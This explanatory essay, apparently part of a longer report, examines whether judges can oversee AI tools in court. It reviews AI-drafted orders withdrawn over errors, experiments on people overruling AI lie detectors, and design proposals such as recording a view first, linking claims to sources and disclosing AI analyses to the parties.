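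Both judges later acknowledged that their staff had used AI to help draft the orders, PYMNTS reports. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' rules, and Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity. Both said the orders had gone out without their chambers' usual review.

If so, the two cases show that a review requirement does not work if an unreviewed draft can still reach the public record. They do not show that judges miss AI errors when they look for them. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* quotes David Kemp, who teaches at Rutgers Law School, as calling a ban on interns' use of AI a "knee-jerk reaction". Kemp would instead teach interns when to use it. The ban already in place in Neals's chambers did not prevent the error there.

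### Rejecting right answers

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte and colleagues asked 373 people to act as judges. Each person read ten statements about surgery, car accidents or missed deadlines, and half of the statements contained embedded lies. Each statement came with an AI lie detector's verdict, on a scale from −50 (very confident it was a lie) to +50 (very confident it was true). Participants gave their own verdicts on the same scale.

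The researchers simulated the detector by generating verdicts from the known answers. They made it right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others, and told participants its accuracy. People followed the more accurate detector more closely, but were reluctant to accept a lie verdict from either. Their answers were on average 19 points closer to the truthful end of the scale when the detector classified a statement as a lie, but only 5 points closer to the deceptive end when it classified one as true.

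Loconte and colleagues measured performance with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher truthfulness score than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect judgment gives 1.

| Detector | AUC of the detector alone | AUC of people using it |
|---|---|---|
| 89% accurate | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 54% accurate | 0.54 | 0.57 |

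People made the good detector much worse, and their small improvement to the weaker one could be due to chance. In a 2021 experiment by Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere, a classifier was 69% accurate alone, but its accuracy fell to chance level when people could overrule or adjust its verdicts.

Overconfidence seems to be part of the reason. Even participants who knew the detector was right 89% of the time rated their own performance, on average, slightly better than the detector's.

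People also moved further from an accusation when the detector was more confident, which Loconte and colleagues interpret as an aversion to confident accusations. Some of this may be arithmetic, since a participant who ignored the detector and always answered +10 would be 55 points from a verdict of −45 but only 15 points from a verdict of −5. This would not explain the fall in AUC, though.

The participants spent about 49 seconds on each statement and had no other evidence. A judge with a signal log and the driver's phone messages might well make better decisions about when to overrule a detector.

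### Paying for a verdict

People can also trust a lie detector too much, especially if they asked for its opinion. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues had 2,040 people each judge one statement about someone's weekend plans. Participants knew that half the statements were lies. They earned a bonus for a correct answer, and an accusation could cost the statement's writer a bonus.

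This time the detector was a real classifier that was 67% accurate. Some participants saw its result automatically, while others could buy it for five pence.

| Participants | Accused the writer of lying | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 19% | 46% |
| Saw the verdict automatically | 30% | 56% |
| Chose to buy the verdict | 58% | 58% |
| Chose not to buy it | 20% | 47% |

When the classifier called a statement a lie, 85% of people who had bought its verdict accused the writer of lying, compared with 40% of those who saw the verdict automatically. To check whether buyers were simply more suspicious people, the researchers let another group request the verdict but never showed it to them. Those who asked for it accused 28% of writers and those who did not accused 21%, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing the verdict seems to explain most of the increase in accusations.

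Only about a third of participants bought the verdict when they could. A judge who orders an analysis of the driver's testimony is more like those buyers than like people who receive a verdict they never wanted. If judges behave as the buyers did, those most willing to use a lie detector may be the least likely to question it.

The reluctance that lowered accuracy in these experiments could protect honest witnesses in court, where lies may be rarer. This classifier flagged 81% of lies but also 47% of true statements. If one witness in ten were lying, about 16% of those it flagged would be liars. At that rate, even a detector that was right 89% of the time would be wrong about more than half of the witnesses it flagged.

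### A judge and an AI that disagree

Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, tested whether mock jurors trust a judge's advice more than an AI's. In two experiments, each with more than 1,700 Japanese adults, participants read about a murder and used an eight-point scale to choose between prison and a suspended sentence. An experienced judge recommended one and an AI recommended the other.

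Swapping the two recommendations made no significant difference. The facts of the case mattered much more. In the first experiment, where higher ratings were closer to prison, the average rating was 5.2 when the defendant had killed a chronically ill husband she was fed up with, and 3.4 when she had killed a husband who abused her. Xie later confirmed that any effect of swapping the advisers in the first experiment was negligible, but found the second experiment inconclusive.

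Because every group received advice, it is unclear whether participants gave the two advisers equal weight because they trusted both or because they ignored both. In the first experiment, 948 of the 1,735 participants were excluded for failing attention checks. Neither recommendation contained a planted error, so the results cannot show whether jurors would catch one. A more useful experiment for courts would give judges faulty summaries of testimony and count how many of the faults they found.

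### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. Green argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, help governments justify using flawed tools, and let the agencies and companies responsible avoid blame. He would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, then submit the plan to public review before using the tool.

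The fairness experiments by Chen and colleagues support part of this argument, because they suggest a court could win public trust with token human review that catches no errors.

One reply is that oversight fails because of how it is designed, and that better designs could work. Design can change how often people follow a machine. In the weekend-plans experiment, they followed the same classifier's accusations 40% or 85% of the time depending on whether they had asked for its verdict. But a good design has to make people follow the machine when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Green's proposal would allow such a design if it were tested before a court relied on it.

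Human review may also work better for some errors than for others. A law clerk can look up a citation and find that the case does not exist, but has no comparable way to check a score for the driver's honesty.

### Recording a view first

One design requires the judge to write down a provisional view before seeing the AI's output. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy tested the effect of timing with clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show. Two contestants talk and then secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a prize. If only one steals, that person takes everything. Nearly all promise to split, but 46% steal.

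In the experiment, 597 people watched 20 clips and estimated the chance that a contestant would steal. Some participants saw an algorithm's flags on four of the clips, either before or after watching. Three of the flags were correct.

| When participants saw the flag | Estimate for "very likely to split" | Estimate for "very likely to steal" | Correct on "very likely to steal" |
|---|---|---|---|
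| Never | 37% | 44% | 41% |
| After the clip | 36% | 53% | 47% |
| Before the clip | 27% | 65% | 61% |

The first row shows answers about the same clips without flags. Flags shown first had a much larger effect than flags shown afterward, and they improved accuracy because most of them were correct. Flags shown afterward had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, and participants in that group mostly said they had relied on their own beliefs.

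Forming a view first therefore protects people from a bad tool but reduces the benefit of a good one. Nobody has measured a lie detector's accuracy on witnesses in court, so protection seems more important there. The anchoring effect, in which a number seen early pulls later estimates toward it, is another reason to keep a score from the judge at first. *Man and machine* (2026) lists anchoring among the biases researchers have found in judges.

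The judge should still wait until all the evidence is in, because in the experiment by Bessis and colleagues, asking people for a provisional rating halfway through a case more than doubled the effect of evidence order. With a written view, a court can also see later which decisions the AI changed. If independent proof emerges in some of those cases, the court can check whether the changes were improvements.

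### Linking each claim to its source

Another design links every statement in an AI summary to its source page. If a summary includes a false statement that the driver admitted being late, the judge can open the linked page and see that she did not.

There is little direct evidence on how well this works. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025) tested 206 law students, comparing AI summaries of legal complaints with AI highlighting inside the complaints. Highlighting keeps the reader in the original document, much as links are meant to do. But the experiment was about efficiency, so it doesn't show whether highlighting helps readers catch more errors.

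A link from a summary to its source helps only if somebody follows it and reads enough to see whether the source supports the claim. Links also don't help a reader find what the summary leaves out. If the software omits that the woman at the bus stop "heard a bang and turned round", the summary will have no link to those words.

A court could look for omissions by comparing AI summaries with human ones. A judge writing in Judicature describes asking law clerks and interns who knew a case to summarize parts of the trial testimony, to compare their skill and speed with an AI tool's. Courts can also test a tool after a decision, when the tool can no longer influence the result. Bloomberg Government reports that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, wrote 130 pages of findings and legal conclusions in the usual way and had an AI tool draft its own version only after he released the order.

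### Letting the parties check

The parties know the case well and have a strong reason to find mistakes that hurt them. Lawyers in the case noticed the errors in both withdrawn orders and raised them with the court. They could do so because the orders were public and anyone could look up the cases and laws cited in them.

A summary that stays in the judge's chambers gets no such check. The driver's lawyer would probably notice at once if the summary left out the bang, but the court would have to let her see it. Before the judgment, a court could give both sides any AI analysis of the evidence and time to respond. They would also need some explanation of how the system reached its result. The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in 2021 that a right to contest a decision means little without an explanation of the decision.

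Courts have not always required an explanation of how software reached its result. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence after the trial judge had considered a software-generated score for the defendant's risk of reoffending. The company behind the software kept secret how it weighed the defendant's answers. The court required warnings about the score's limits but did not require the company to disclose its method.

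Disclosure would add time and cost. Two withdrawn orders are weak evidence that it works, because errors the lawyers missed would not have been discovered. Disclosure also works best for people with good lawyers. If the pedestrian represented himself, he would have the same right to object to the summary but might not notice what was missing.
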